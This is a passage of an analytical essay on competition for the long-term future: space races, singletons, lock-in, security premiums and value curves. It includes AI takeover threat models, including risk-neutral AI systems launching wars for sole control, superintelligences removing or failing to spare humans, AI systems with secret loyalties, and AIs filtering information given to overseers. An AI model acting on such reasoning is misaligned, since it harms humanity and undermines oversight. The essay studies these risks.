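*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the first actor to start building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, would have a large advantage. The collectors power asteroid mining, which supplies material for more collectors. In an earlier plan that the post builds on, miners collect 99% of the material in the last four years of a 31-year project. An actor with a small head start could therefore have about five times as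 much energy as its follower near the end. In the post's example, a rival that notices a $500 million project four years after the cycle of mining and building begins would need $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also shade its rivals' collectors by building closer to the Sun.

The post's author admits that the estimated construction time of 20 to 60 years is a personal judgement. One commenter doubted that anyone would gain a lead, since everyone with the necessary technology would start at once for fear of falling behind. Another compared today's space industry with a medieval blacksmith asked to build a modern battery factory, and thought that nobody could make that much progress in secret. Davidson suggested that Earth has so much room for growth that one actor might become dominant before space matters. If so, growth on Earth would settle the division of power, and the race for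 the solar system would only confirm it.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Beyond the solar system, competition for unclaimed resources could also reduce the total. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonisation in which small craft, called seeds, land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and send out new seeds. In the model, nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever lands first. Colonists' values differ or change over time, and colonies make their own decisions.

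After enough generations, the only colonists at the front are those who did what was needed to stay there. Hanson shows that, on average, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis at the front survives to start a new colony. If more than one survived, some descendants could give up a little of this growth to travel faster, overtake the others and become the new front. This competition for speed uses up any surplus and makes durable seeds extremely valuable. If a trillion ordinary seeds must leave for one to arrive, and a sturdier design halves the death rate per unit of distance, only a million of the sturdier seeds are needed, so colonists would spend up to a million times as many resources on each one.

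Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. His main purpose was to explain why astronomers see so much unused matter and no sign of aliens. But the model also implies that an actor's initial share matters little after many generations, because by then the descendants of the fastest colonists control the front. The locust-like values Carlsmith describes would do best in this environment.

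However, a civilisation that values something besides expansion may be able to expand almost as fast as one that doesn't. If it wants to fill the universe with happy lives, it can first expand as fast as its rivals and build what it wants once the best sites are taken. Its probes only need to carry extra instructions. If these slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe also limits how far anyone can travel, so selection has limited time to work. And computers can compare copies of their instructions to correct errors, which makes values much less likely to change than in Hanson's model. The strategy still requires a civilisation patient enough to wait until the race is over.

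### Two galaxies

Wei Dai used a small game to argue that such a race can waste resources even between just two players. Each owns half of a galaxy, and both want a second galaxy of the same size. They choose how much of their holdings to burn in the race, and divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned, which is Tullock's contest function with an exponent of 1. If player A burns a and player B burns b, A ends up with

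0.5 − a + a / (a + b)

For each additional unit it burns, A gains b / (a + b)² of the second galaxy. It stops when this gain falls to 1, because burning more would lose more than it wins. B reasons the same way, so both burn a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what they own. Each keeps the other quarter and wins half of the second galaxy. Together they end up with 1.5 galaxies, whereas a single owner with no rival would have kept 2.

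Suppose instead that one player starts with 99% of the first galaxy and the other with 1%. The smaller player burns its entire share. The larger one burns 9% of a galaxy and wins nine tenths of the second galaxy. The smaller player finishes with a tenth of a galaxy, about 5% of the 1.9 that remain. Like the poorer side in the paradox of power, the smaller player gains because its rival has more to lose by burning resources and so holds back.

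This advantage depends on the unclaimed territory being small. If it is ten times as large as the first galaxy, the smaller player ends up with 3% of the total. If it is at least a hundred times as large, the larger player burns everything too, and the smaller player again ends up with 1%. The waste is also small, because burning one galaxy to win a hundred loses less than 1% of the total. Even if the winners burned each new region to reach another ten times as large, they would lose only about a tenth overall. Wei Dai's figure of a quarter is therefore too high when the unclaimed territory is much larger than what the players already own.

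### Cheap probes and close finishes

Ryan Greenblatt expected little waste for a different reason. As he understands it, a civilisation could use a tiny fraction of its resources to send an enormous number of probes at nearly the highest possible speed, so burning more would achieve nothing. He said he wasn't very confident and hadn't studied the question closely. Another participant added that going faster than 99.9% of light speed can't help much. Wei Dai agreed about speed, but answered that a player could still burn resources on more ships, including warships.

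Sandberg (2018) calculates in *Space races* that if a group makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, the probes can reach a speed of c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light. With a tenth of the mass in probes, that is 99.5% of light speed. Dust and radiation make much higher speeds dangerous. Even the most extreme speeds he considers would need only the energy from a region that is tiny compared with the reachable universe. He concludes that settling space need not waste significant resources, except when rivals already at the speed limit launch vast numbers of probes as lottery tickets. Early conflicts could also be very wasteful, since he thinks resources may be worth far more if saved for the distant future.

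Even if probes require few resources and the race to launch them wastes almost nothing, small holders can end up with nothing. Sandberg finds that if two groups have the same technology and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources takes everything. It sends the same probes to the same places and uses its extra energy to arrive earlier. For example, suppose two groups hold 51% and 49% of the available resources and launch equal numbers of identical probes at about 99.5% of light speed. Over a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of the universe, the larger group arrives about 400,000 years earlier. Its slightly higher speed can be worth very little for the time it saves, but it can still decide who owns the destination.

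A weaker group does better if it can keep its targets secret. It can then send fewer, faster probes to a few places and get there first. In Sandberg's model, a holder of 1% against a single rival with 99% could reach about 1% of destinations first, as long as the rival doesn't find out which ones. A weaker group can also exploit a stronger one's mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival first spends some years gathering resources nearby and arrives after 214 years. Going straight there would have taken the rival 361 years. The larger group could have prevented the loss by claiming the nearby resources itself.

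Once both groups reach the speed limit, using more energy no longer makes a probe arrive earlier. Each probe then has roughly the same chance of arriving first, so a small holder's chances again depend on how many probes it can launch.

### Holding what one has claimed

A claim to resources helps its owner only if stronger rivals can't take them later. Sandberg assumes they can't, because a defender able to convert matter into energy could destroy its resources before surrendering them, and the invader would have used more resources than it gained. This threat protects small holders as well as large ones against invaders who want the resources, but not against invaders who only want the owner gone.

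*3 stages of competition for the long term future* includes a rough guess that a star system with a Dyson swarm could hold off an attack from a similar system using a fifth of its own energy, and perhaps as little as a twentieth. Settlers would be in more danger during the first two decades after arrival, because they would not yet have built a swarm and fights between spacecraft probably favour the attacker.

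If these ratios also held for groups of systems, an actor holding about 17% of all systems could survive an attack by everyone else under the first guess, and one holding about 5% could under the second. A holder of 1% would be too weak in both cases if the others could strike together, but that might be difficult across interstellar distances. An attacker a hundred light years away has to choose its weapons without knowing what defences they will meet. After the weapons arrive, it has to wait another century to see whether they worked, and by then a surviving defender could have rebuilt everything.

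## What changes when no rival is left

An actor that controls everything no longer has to fear coalitions, surprise attacks or neighbours that grow faster. Nobody could take its holdings back, and it would use no resources for defence or war. Its rules would apply everywhere, and it could perhaps make its control permanent. The last percentage point of the world's resources might therefore be worth more to it than any earlier one.

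In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

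This definition requires less than total control. Nobody can be in a position to threaten the agency, but other people can still own things, and Bostrom expects that a singleton could contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. His examples include a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and a democratic world republic. If the benefits of having no rivals come from being a singleton, an actor gets most of them when it defeats its last dangerous rival, which may be long before it owns everything.

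*Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter from Bostrom's later book, explains why he thinks opponents matter more than ability. He defines a "wise singleton sustainability threshold", the level of ability at which an actor could take over much of the accessible universe if it were patient, careful about risks to its existence, internally coordinated and unopposed. The threshold appears to be low, since human intelligence would be enough. But this thought experiment removes impatience and internal conflict along with the opponents, so it doesn't show how much the absence of rivals matters by itself.

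### Security against a fair lottery

Unlike a holder of 1%, a holder of 100% has no rival that could take its share. In a fair contest, however, the holder of 1% also has a one in a hundred chance of winning everything, so its expected share is the same as if it were guaranteed to keep its 1% forever. A holder of 99% has a one in a hundred chance of losing everything, and removing its rival would raise its expected share by exactly one percentage point. If both actors are risk-neutral, neither benefits from a guarantee that it will keep its current share.

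Security has a value of its own only if conflict destroys wealth, the actor is at a disadvantage, or the actor dislikes risk. In the contest for a hundred places, a type with 99 places and a 5% disadvantage loses everything about one time in twenty, so removing its rival's single place is worth about five percentage points, instead of the one it would be worth in an even contest. With 10,000 places, a rival with 1% of them and the same 5% advantage has a 99.2% chance of taking over. The holder of the other 99% can then expect less than 1% of the future, but would get all of it by removing the rival.

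This is a real discontinuity at total control, and it is larger than the one created by the invented rule in the first section. It requires a rival that is better at competing and free to use its advantage. An actor strong enough to remove such a rival could often stop it from growing instead, and so keep its 99%. The discontinuity therefore appears only if containing the rival is impossible or takes more resources than the rival is worth.

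### What war and defence take away

If conflict destroys wealth, it leaves every holder worse off on average, even if it is a fair lottery that keeps each holder's expected share of what survives the same. Suppose each year brings a 1% chance of a war that destroys half of everything. The total then shrinks by an average of 0.5% a year, and about 61% remains after a century. A holder of 1% can expect about 0.61% of the original total, while a sole owner with nobody to fight keeps all of it. Sole control is therefore worth about 165 times as much as a 1% share, not 100 times. This extra value from ending war is a security premium. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of danger.

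| Yearly chance of a war that destroys half of everything | Average amount left after a century | Worth of sole control relative to a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 105 times |
| 0.5% | 78% | 128 times |
| 1% | 61% | 165 times |
| 2% | 37% | 273 times |
| 5% | 8% | about 1,260 times |

The premium also depends on how long the danger lasts. If the yearly chance of war stayed at 1% for a thousand years instead of a hundred, less than 1% of the total would remain on average, and sole control would be worth about 15,000 times as much as a 1% share.

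These figures assume that everything a war destroys is lost permanently. But an economy that loses half its output may recover within decades, and that delay matters very little to an actor who cares about the next billion years. For such an actor, the important losses are permanent ones such as extinction. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction for a century leaves about 90% of the future on average, so sole control would be worth about 110 times a 1% share. The premium is therefore largest for an actor that mainly wants to preserve what exists now.

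The calculation also doesn't specify when the danger of war ends. If a rival with 1% of the world could start the same destructive war, an actor with 99% could expect only about 60% of the original total, and would gain 40 percentage points by removing the rival. But in Lanchester's model, a force outnumbered 99 to 1 destroys almost nothing. Unless the last rival has something like a nuclear arsenal, an actor gains most of the premium by becoming dominant, and little more by taking the final percentage point.

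Peacetime defence adds less to the premium than war does. If every holder spends 3% of its income on weapons that a sole owner wouldn't need, sole control is worth about 103 times a 1% share. If defence slows growth from 3% a year to 2.8% for a century, the figure rises to about 121. A sole owner would save only part of this, since it would still need police, surveillance and some protection against revolt.

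An actor may also have to fight the war that sole control is supposed to prevent. Zweibelson (2023), an innovation director at the United States Space Command, calls this the "singleton paradox". An AI singleton could free civilisation from war, or trigger a catastrophic war between those who have a working singleton and those trying to build one.

Suppose two holders each own half the world and face the 1% yearly danger of war for a century. Each can then expect about 30% of the original total. One of them could instead start a war now that destroys half of everything and leaves the winner in sole control. The winner would have 50% of the original total, so attacking is better than waiting only if the attacker's chance of winning is above about 61%.

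People who dislike risk have more reason to want the security of sole control, but also more reason to avoid gambling to get it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* says that people are wary of staking all their capital on an even chance of doubling it, and that states are very rarely willing to risk all their territory to gain a tenth more. It reports Bostrom's view that many factors that stop humans from using a decisive advantage to form a singleton would not apply to artificial systems. In the example above, a risk-neutral system with a 65% chance of victory would attack, while a government with the same odds might well decline.

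### The same peace by agreement

A binding agreement could bring the same gain without a sole owner. If a hundred equal holders could commit never to fight, each would keep 1% of an undamaged total, and sole control would again be worth exactly 100 times as much as one holder's share. Under such an agreement, each of the two holders in the last example could expect 50%. That is as much as either would get from a war it was certain to win, so neither would have reason to attack.

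Bostrom also attributes the main benefit to coordination. In his account, the one essential property all singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races and waste in the race for space. He suggests that a singleton could even arise from a self-enforcing moral code whose followers give each other preferential treatment. Once enough people had joined and could tell who was complying, the rest would have a selfish reason to join too.

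An imperfect agreement can still be useful. If it lowered the yearly chance of war from 1% to 0.1%, about 95% of everything would remain after a century instead of 61%. That gain is almost nine tenths of what sole control could add. But if the yearly chance stayed at 0.1% for ten thousand years, less than 1% would remain, so over very long periods an agreement can replace sole control only if it keeps making war less likely.

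Reaching the agreement may be the harder part. Fearon's commitment problem still applies, because a party that expects to become much stronger has to bind itself before that happens. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection could help, and Bostrom includes both among the technologies that might lead to a singleton. He thinks wider use of cryptography could work against singletons that rely on strong central control. Hidden activity would also make a treaty harder to monitor.

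### Rules without exceptions

Some rules fail if even one holder of power breaks them. A ban on weapons that can destroy the world is one example. A ban on reckless colonisation is another, because a single colonist who ignores it can end up at the front of the expansion. It seems to follow that such rules work only under total control, and that 99% control is almost useless for enforcing them.

Suppose each independent state has a 1% chance of breaking the rule within a century, however many states there are. With a hundred states, the chance that at least one breaks it is about 63%. That falls to about 10% if they merge into ten states, to 2% if they merge into two, and to 1% if only one is left. In this example, most of the reduction in risk comes from the early mergers, and the last one lowers it by only one percentage point.

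The result changes if the last holdout intends to break the ban. An actor that controls 99% of the world then gets nothing from the ban until it can stop that holdout. This may require inspectors or an attack on a single laboratory, but the dominant actor could do either without taking the rest of the holdout's property.

Rules that slow their followers down have a different problem, because anyone they don't cover can eventually outgrow the rest. Bostrom argues that a singleton could change which traits help agents survive and spread, and so steer evolution away from outcomes nobody wants. For example, it might tax the locust-like actors that Carlsmith worries about. Suppose such a tax lowers growth from 3% to 2% a year for 99% of the world, while the other 1% escapes it. The rule could work well for centuries, but the exempt group would catch up with everyone else after about 470 years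 and then pull further ahead.

### Making control permanent

Controlling the whole world today does not guarantee control of the whole future. A ruler with a 0.1% chance of losing power each year would last a thousand years on average, a tiny fraction of the billions of years that civilisation might continue. Total control brings most of the future only if the chance of overthrow keeps falling. If it starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the ruler has about an 82% chance of never losing power. Every rule in the table in the first section assumes that a holder of 100% of power today gets all of the future, which overstates the holder's share unless something makes its control last.

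Writers on the long-run future call such a lasting state *lock-in*. The physicist Jess Riedel, whose definition appears in the post *what is lock in*, considers an AGI singleton's values locked in if they do not change over time. A singleton whose values change therefore doesn't count, however secure it is. Bostrom thinks a singleton might remain stable forever if it could prevent internal challenges with surveillance, mind control and other security technologies.

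In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would make very long lock-in technically feasible. Human rulers die and their successors have different goals, but an AI system could preserve a detailed description of its goals without losing information. Institutions built on such systems could pursue those goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

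Keeping several digital copies can make storage this reliable. Suppose each copy of a set of goals has a 1% chance of being corrupted in any century, independently of the others. A single copy would more likely than not be corrupted within about 7,000 years. With five copies, the system can compare them every century and restore any that differ from the majority. It then fails only if at least three are corrupted in the same century, and the chance of that is about one in 100,000 per century. More copies or more frequent comparisons would reduce the chance further.

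Total control does not require a single owner. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a case where a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution together and give it the means to defend itself. The founders could instruct it to guarantee each of them its present share. A founder with 1% of the world would then have 1% forever, while a holder of the same size outside the agreement might get nothing. Permanence therefore makes it more important to belong to the group that can impose it, but members of that group keep the same share.

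### The last 0.001%

In the comments on Grace's post, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, pointed out that people already take over small fractions of the world by earning income and owning property. He could imagine AI systems accumulating 99.999% of all wealth by trading with people, and knew of no theorem showing that they must then steal the last 0.001%. Stealing it would yield very little, so even a small cost of fighting or organising the theft could make it unprofitable. He expected superintelligent systems to compete with one another as well as with humans, which would make seizing the world much harder than overpowering humanity alone.

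Another commenter replied that even a small risk from leaving the remnant alone can outweigh the value of the property stolen from it. The stronger side may have underestimated how much the remnant controls, or the remnant might find an extremely effective use for its tiny share and grow back. If leaving the remnant alone creates a 0.1% chance of losing half of the future, removing it is worth 0.05% of everything, or fifty times what it owns.

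The remnant would also have time to recover. If it started with 0.001% of the world and its holdings grew 5% a year relative to everyone else's, it would hold half the world in about 236 years. A dominant actor planning for millions of years therefore can't ignore a rival merely because it is small now.

But attacking the remnant is also risky. If an attack has a 0.2% chance of going just as badly, for instance because it provokes the use of a hidden weapon or splits the attacker's own coalition, leaving the remnant alone is safer. The dominant actor can also watch the remnant and limit what it builds, which would remove much of the danger without a fight, so the reply to Barnett is strongest when surveillance is unreliable.

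The commenter accepted that strong groups sometimes leave weak ones alone for positive reasons, as people do with animals and the Amish, but thought someone would have to show that AI systems would have such reasons. The commenter said that if there were several AI systems, humans might be removed even if only one system slightly preferred it, because attack is probably easier than defence. That system could pay a trivial sum to compensate any other that preferred to keep humans. Another participant answered that superintelligent systems would still have coordination problems, so such a deal would be hard to arrange.

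Whether conquest yields more than it uses up also depends on technology. According to a discussion of the historian Azar Gat's work on war that one commenter quoted, peaceful investment may have raised Roman output per person by about a quarter over three centuries, while conquest enlarged the empire from about 5 million people to more than 60 million. Industry later made peaceful investment far more productive, and made war more likely to destroy the machines and skilled people worth capturing. The commenter thought this shift could reverse if an actor could turn raw matter into computers and copy its best workers, because a conqueror would then lose little by destroying a place before taking it.

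Others thought the main danger to a remnant was that a stronger actor would destroy it as a side effect. Even if humans own very little, they live on a planet with about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms of useful matter, and an AI that dismantled Earth to build solar collectors would kill them even if it did not want their property. Barnett replied that people would need only enough wealth, in absolute terms, to pay for a habitable shelter. He also expected the problem to matter only after much more economic growth, by which time people might have moved their minds onto computers.

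*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* explains why people might not be spared in that situation, even if sparing them took very little. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight by giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy. The essay compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which he would refuse. People couldn't rely on trade either. Arnault might pay $77 for a biscuit, but not if he could buy one for less elsewhere. One reader who found the comparison compelling noted as an exception that Jeff Bezos paid to raise Apollo 11's rocket engines from the seabed for a museum, but added that the public doesn't get to choose such gifts.

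In Barnett's example, the strong side must act to take the last 0.001%, so the remnant is protected if acting uses even a small amount of resources. In the solar collector example, the strong side must act to spare the remnant, so the same small use of resources counts against sparing it. A small group that owns a remote asteroid is in the first situation, while one living on matter or sunlight that others are about to use is in the second.

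### Trouble inside

Total control removes every independent rival, but the actor that holds it may be a government, a company or millions of AI systems, and its parts can still disagree. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes an imagined United States council that controls all national AI development. A company called Apex holds three of the nine seats, and the council runs entirely on Apex's AI systems, which draft the proposals and filter the information that the other members receive. Apex can therefore direct the council without a majority or a coup. If this council ruled the world, no outsider could threaten it, but six of its nine members would still have lost most of their influence over the future.

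Human rulers have always faced a related problem, because they need many people to carry out their orders. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that running Amazon takes about 1.5 million. AI workforces could do such work without a ruler having to persuade so many people that it is acceptable. The ruler would no longer depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey, but would depend on AI systems instead. Anyone who secretly made those systems loyal to themselves, or hacked into them, could take over from within.

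An unthreatened ruler can also fail through its own mistakes. Bostrom points out that a badly run state today may lose people to emigration, fall behind its competitors or copy a neighbour that does better, but a bad singleton has no neighbours to learn from. If a hundred states each have a 10% chance of ruining themselves, a tenth of the world fails on average, and the other states can take over or repair what is left. If a singleton has the same 10% chance, the average initial loss is the same, but a failure ruins the whole world at once and leaves nobody to repair the damage.

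Storing values without error doesn't settle what they mean. An AI system could keep an instruction to protect people word for word for a million years and still have to decide whether a copy of a human mind counts as a person. If its answer changes, the world changes too, even though the instruction is the same. Letting the founders decide such cases would bring back the disagreements among them that the instruction was supposed to end.

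Tests would have to catch disobedient systems before they take control. *Here Are The Pathways* describes Forethought's proposal for audits that look for secret loyalties, meaning hidden objectives that favour a particular person or group. Comparing copies of a system protects a ruler's goals from accidental corruption, but it would not replace such an audit. If someone plants a loyalty during training, every copy has it, and the comparison preserves it along with the ruler's goals.

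## What a share is worth to different goals

Two actors with the same share of the future can disagree about whether to gamble it, because they may differ in how much they value having more. Suppose an actor must choose between a guaranteed 1% of the future's resources and a gamble that yields all of them with probability p and nothing otherwise. The lowest p at which it would gamble depends on how much more its goal values all the resources than 1% of them.

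If an actor wants as many copies of some object as possible, such as paperclips, the value it places on resources is *linear*, because twice the resources make twice as many copies. It gambles if p is above 1%. If an actor wants a fixed population to live in comfort, the value is *diminishing*, because the first resources provide food and homes and later ones only luxuries. If value grows with the square root of the share, 1% of the future is worth a tenth as much as the whole, so the actor gambles only if p is above 10%.

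Value is *increasing* for goals that benefit from scale, such as running one enormous machine whose output grows with the square of the energy it uses. For that machine, the guaranteed 1% is worth 0.01% of the whole, so the actor gambles at any p above 0.01%. Value is *all-or-nothing* for an actor that wants a ban to hold everywhere, so that actor prefers the gamble at any odds.

The table extends this illustration to larger guaranteed shares. The middle columns show how high the chance of winning everything must be for each actor to prefer the gamble.

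| Value | Instead of a sure 1% | Instead of a sure 10% | Instead of a sure 50% | Worth of going from 99% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 10% | 50% | 1% of the total |
| Diminishing (square root) | 10% | 32% | 71% | 0.5% |
| Increasing (squared) | 0.01% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| All-or-nothing | any chance | any chance | any chance | 100% |

Value jumps at total control only in the last row. An actor whose value grows with the square of its share will gamble a small share at terrible odds, but it gains little by removing a rival that is almost beaten. At the other extreme, some goals gain nothing more above a certain share. If a thousandth of the future is enough to keep everyone comfortable, an actor that wants only that and holds 1% has no reason to accept any gamble it might lose.

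### How common is linear value?

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), part of an essay series by the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues, discusses how the value of the future depends on the amount of resources people use well. On a linear view, the two are proportional, so a nearly perfect future requires people to use almost all available resources well. The essay gives a figure of 20 billion galaxies that our civilisation could affect, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Someone with this view would also prefer a 0.001% chance of a nearly perfect future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system.

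Many people find that choice fanatical and conclude that value must have an upper limit. According to the essay, most such limits make little practical difference. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, then everything humans could achieve would add only a tiny amount to the total. Over such a small range, a smooth value curve is almost straight, so the actor behaves as if value were linear.

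An actor might value the total amount of flourishing, wherever it occurs, at its square root. If the rest of the universe is empty, the actor needs a 10% chance of controlling our entire future before it gives up a guaranteed 1% share. If the rest of the universe already contains as much flourishing as our entire future could, the actor needs only a 1.2% chance. If it contains a million times as much, the actor needs a chance of about 1%.

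The curve remains nonlinear for an actor that cares only about what it adds itself, or about its own region or bank balance. Forethought considers such views less plausible as ethics, but the plausibility of an ethical view is a poor guide to what a dictator or an AI will want.

Views that put a low limit on value can also come close to banning bad outcomes if they count good and bad things separately. Suppose that one happy solar system brings an actor halfway to its limit for good things, and that one miserable solar system counts equally against it. A civilisation that fills every reachable star system with happy lives, except for a single miserable one, then achieves less than half of the possible value. Such an actor has little need for a large share of its own, but it has a strong reason to control what happens everywhere else.

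Most people want several things, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers how they would spend cosmic wealth. Once they have satisfied the easier wants, they would spend a larger share on whichever want has the most slowly diminishing returns. That want need not be altruistic, since some people might want ever more years of bliss, copies of themselves, or galaxies as collector's items. Present behaviour is weak evidence that great wealth doesn't make people much more generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

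How people spend extra wealth doesn't settle what they would risk, however, because that also depends on whether they would keep enough to live on if they lost. Suppose comfort takes only a billionth of the future but accounts for 90% of what a person values, and the other 10% grows linearly with their share. A sure 1% of the future is then worth 90.1% as much to them as all of it, so they would refuse to stake their whole share on a chance p of winning everything unless p were above 90.1%. If they could set aside the billionth first, they would stake the rest at any p above 1%.

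### Do black holes reward scale?

Wei Dai has suggested a physical reason why value might rise faster than resources. Useful activity produces entropy, a measure of disorder, and a civilisation has to put that entropy somewhere. A black hole can hold entropy in proportion to its surface area, which grows with the square of its mass, so merging two equal black holes doubles their combined capacity. Working alone, someone with 1% of the matter could therefore dispose of only 0.01% as much entropy as someone who owned all of it, which is the squared rule in the table.

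The physics is standard, and Wolfram's *Black Hole Entropy* also has entropy increasing with the square of the mass. But a small holder can still get a proportional share of the benefit. In Wei Dai's original example, owners pool their matter in one black hole and need a fair way to divide the benefit. He used the Shapley value, which gives each owner its average contribution over all the orders in which they could join. The holder of 1% adds 0.01% of the final capacity if it joins before the holder of 99%, and 1.99% (100% minus 99² / 100²) if it joins second. The average is exactly 1%.

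Under this rule, scale gives owners a reason to merge their matter but leaves their shares proportional. A stronger owner might not accept the rule. If it could make one final offer, it would need to offer the small holder only slightly more than the 0.01% the small holder could get alone. The Shapley value also doesn't always match the owners' proportions. If capacity grew with the cube of the mass, the small holder would get about 1.5%.

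Distance limits the effect too. The expansion of the universe is pulling galaxies apart, so nobody can gather matter from all of them into one black hole. If the future consists of a hundred regions isolated in this way, an actor that owns all of one region gets the full benefit of scale there, and 1% of the total benefit. Wei Dai also acknowledged that other universes might offer better places to put entropy. For example, an open universe without dark energy would cool towards absolute zero and could absorb a practically unlimited amount.

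The squared rule therefore applies only to a holder that cannot pool its matter with its neighbours' and whose goal depends on producing entropy. Computers could in principle do some of their work with almost no wasted energy, and an actor that wants monuments may have little use for more computation.

### What the others do with the rest

Some actors care about what happens in the other 99% of the future. Consider a linear actor that hates its rivals' projects so much that each unit of resources they use cancels one unit of its own. A guaranteed 1% is worth 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98 to it. If it instead gambles, with probability p of taking everything and its rivals taking everything otherwise, the gamble is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This is above −0.98 whenever p is above 1%, the same threshold as for an actor that doesn't care what its rivals do with their share.

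An actor that likes its rivals' projects half as much as its own needs the same odds. So liking or hating its rivals doesn't change the odds a linear actor needs, as long as whatever it loses goes to them. The odds do change if a failed gamble destroys the future instead. The friendly actor values the present division at 0.505, so it needs p to be above 50.5%. The hostile actor values an empty universe at zero, which it prefers to the present division, so it accepts any odds.

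Preferences about rank also create a threshold. Forethought mentions people who might want more galaxy-sized art installations than their rival has. If there are two owners and both spend the same fraction of their shares on art, such a person gets nothing they want from 49% of the future and everything they want from 51%. They have no reason to seek the last percentage point, but they have a strong reason to gamble for a majority.

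### Buying what a share cannot build

A small share can be worth more than its size if its holder trades with others. Suppose Grace's entity, which likes red stripes, holds 1% of the future, the owner of the other 99% does not mind stripes, and adding them everywhere would take 0.5% of all resources. If the entity trades its 1% for the stripes, it gets them throughout the universe, and the larger owner has 99.5% left for its own purposes instead of 99%.

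*Moral Trade* gives a more ordinary example. Victoria cares mainly about animals and Paul mainly about poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria donates 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have acted for the other's cause alone, but both think the trade makes the world better. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* extends the idea to struggles for power between groups with different values.

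Trade works best when one side is easily satisfied. In an example from Forethought, most people would be content with a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while a small group wants to fill the universe with as much wellbeing as possible. If the small group gets all the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. Two linear goals are harder to reconcile, because the best use of matter for one is usually worthless for the other. Even similar goals can clash. Two people who each want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

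Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a limit on these gains. If two linear holders start with half each, a compromise can at most double what each has, by giving both as much as they would get from owning everything. A hundredfold gain for a hundred equal holders would require one design that was almost ideal for every holder's goals.

Far larger gains are possible when the holders also share a weaker goal. In the essay's example, a million people each own a galaxy. They would each most like to fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values. They also value a galaxy of flourishing civilisations a thousandth as much, whoever builds it. Acting separately, they all make simulations, and each gets one unit of value. If they all agree to build civilisations instead, each gets a thousandth of a unit from every one of the million galaxies, or 1,000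 units in total.

A sole owner of the million galaxies would fill them with simulations and get a million units. When everyone cooperates, a one-in-a-million share is therefore worth a thousandth as much as total control, and its holder would gamble it for total control only if the chance of winning were above 0.1%. Without the agreement, the holder would take the gamble at any chance above 0.0001%.

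But each owner would do even better by keeping its own galaxy for simulations while everyone else built civilisations. Governments solve this problem today by taxing people. According to the essay, it is surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, even if superintelligent systems write them. Someone could alter their own mind so that they no longer valued the shared goal and had no reason to contribute. The gain from an agreement also depends on how people divide their spending. If they always devote a fixed fraction to each goal, they won't spend more on the shared one, even when the agreement makes each unit of spending achieve more. An AI gains nothing from such an agreement if nobody else shares any of its goals.

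Trade can also help an actor with an all-or-nothing goal such as a universal ban, which requires everyone's compliance but not their property. An actor with 1% could divide everything it has equally among ninety-nine neighbours who also hold 1% each, raising each one's holdings by about 1%. If each neighbour would lose less than that by complying with the ban, they would all gain by accepting. But the ban is worthless to the actor unless everyone agrees, so every neighbour has a reason to sign last and demand more.

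Bargaining can also make things worse. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he would have preferred a world without Alice. A majority could also ban something that only a minority values, even on the minority's own property. The value of a small share therefore depends on what its holder is allowed to do with it, as well as on what others will sell.

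### Betting everything, again and again

A commenter on Grace's post pointed out that risk-neutral agents tend to go bankrupt, because an agent that keeps accepting double-or-nothing bets at slightly better than even odds eventually loses everything. The commenter therefore thought such agents would matter less in a typical future. Another commenter had worried about an agent that would gamble all its gains on a 0.1% chance of an enormous prize, whereas a successful businessman might see no reason to risk what he has.

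As in the Moran process, the average can be high even when ruin is common. An agent that starts with 1% of the world and wins six double-or-nothing bets in a row has 64%. If each bet has a 51% chance of success, the agent wins all six about 1.8% of the time and otherwise ends up with nothing. Its average holding still rises to about 1.13%. A risk-neutral agent cares only about that average, so the likelihood of ruin gives it no reason to stop.

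The observation does help to predict who will hold power. In most worlds few gamblers would succeed, but in a small fraction of worlds one gambler would own most of what there is. Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcomes can't ignore those worlds just because they are rare.

### Paying an AI not to gamble

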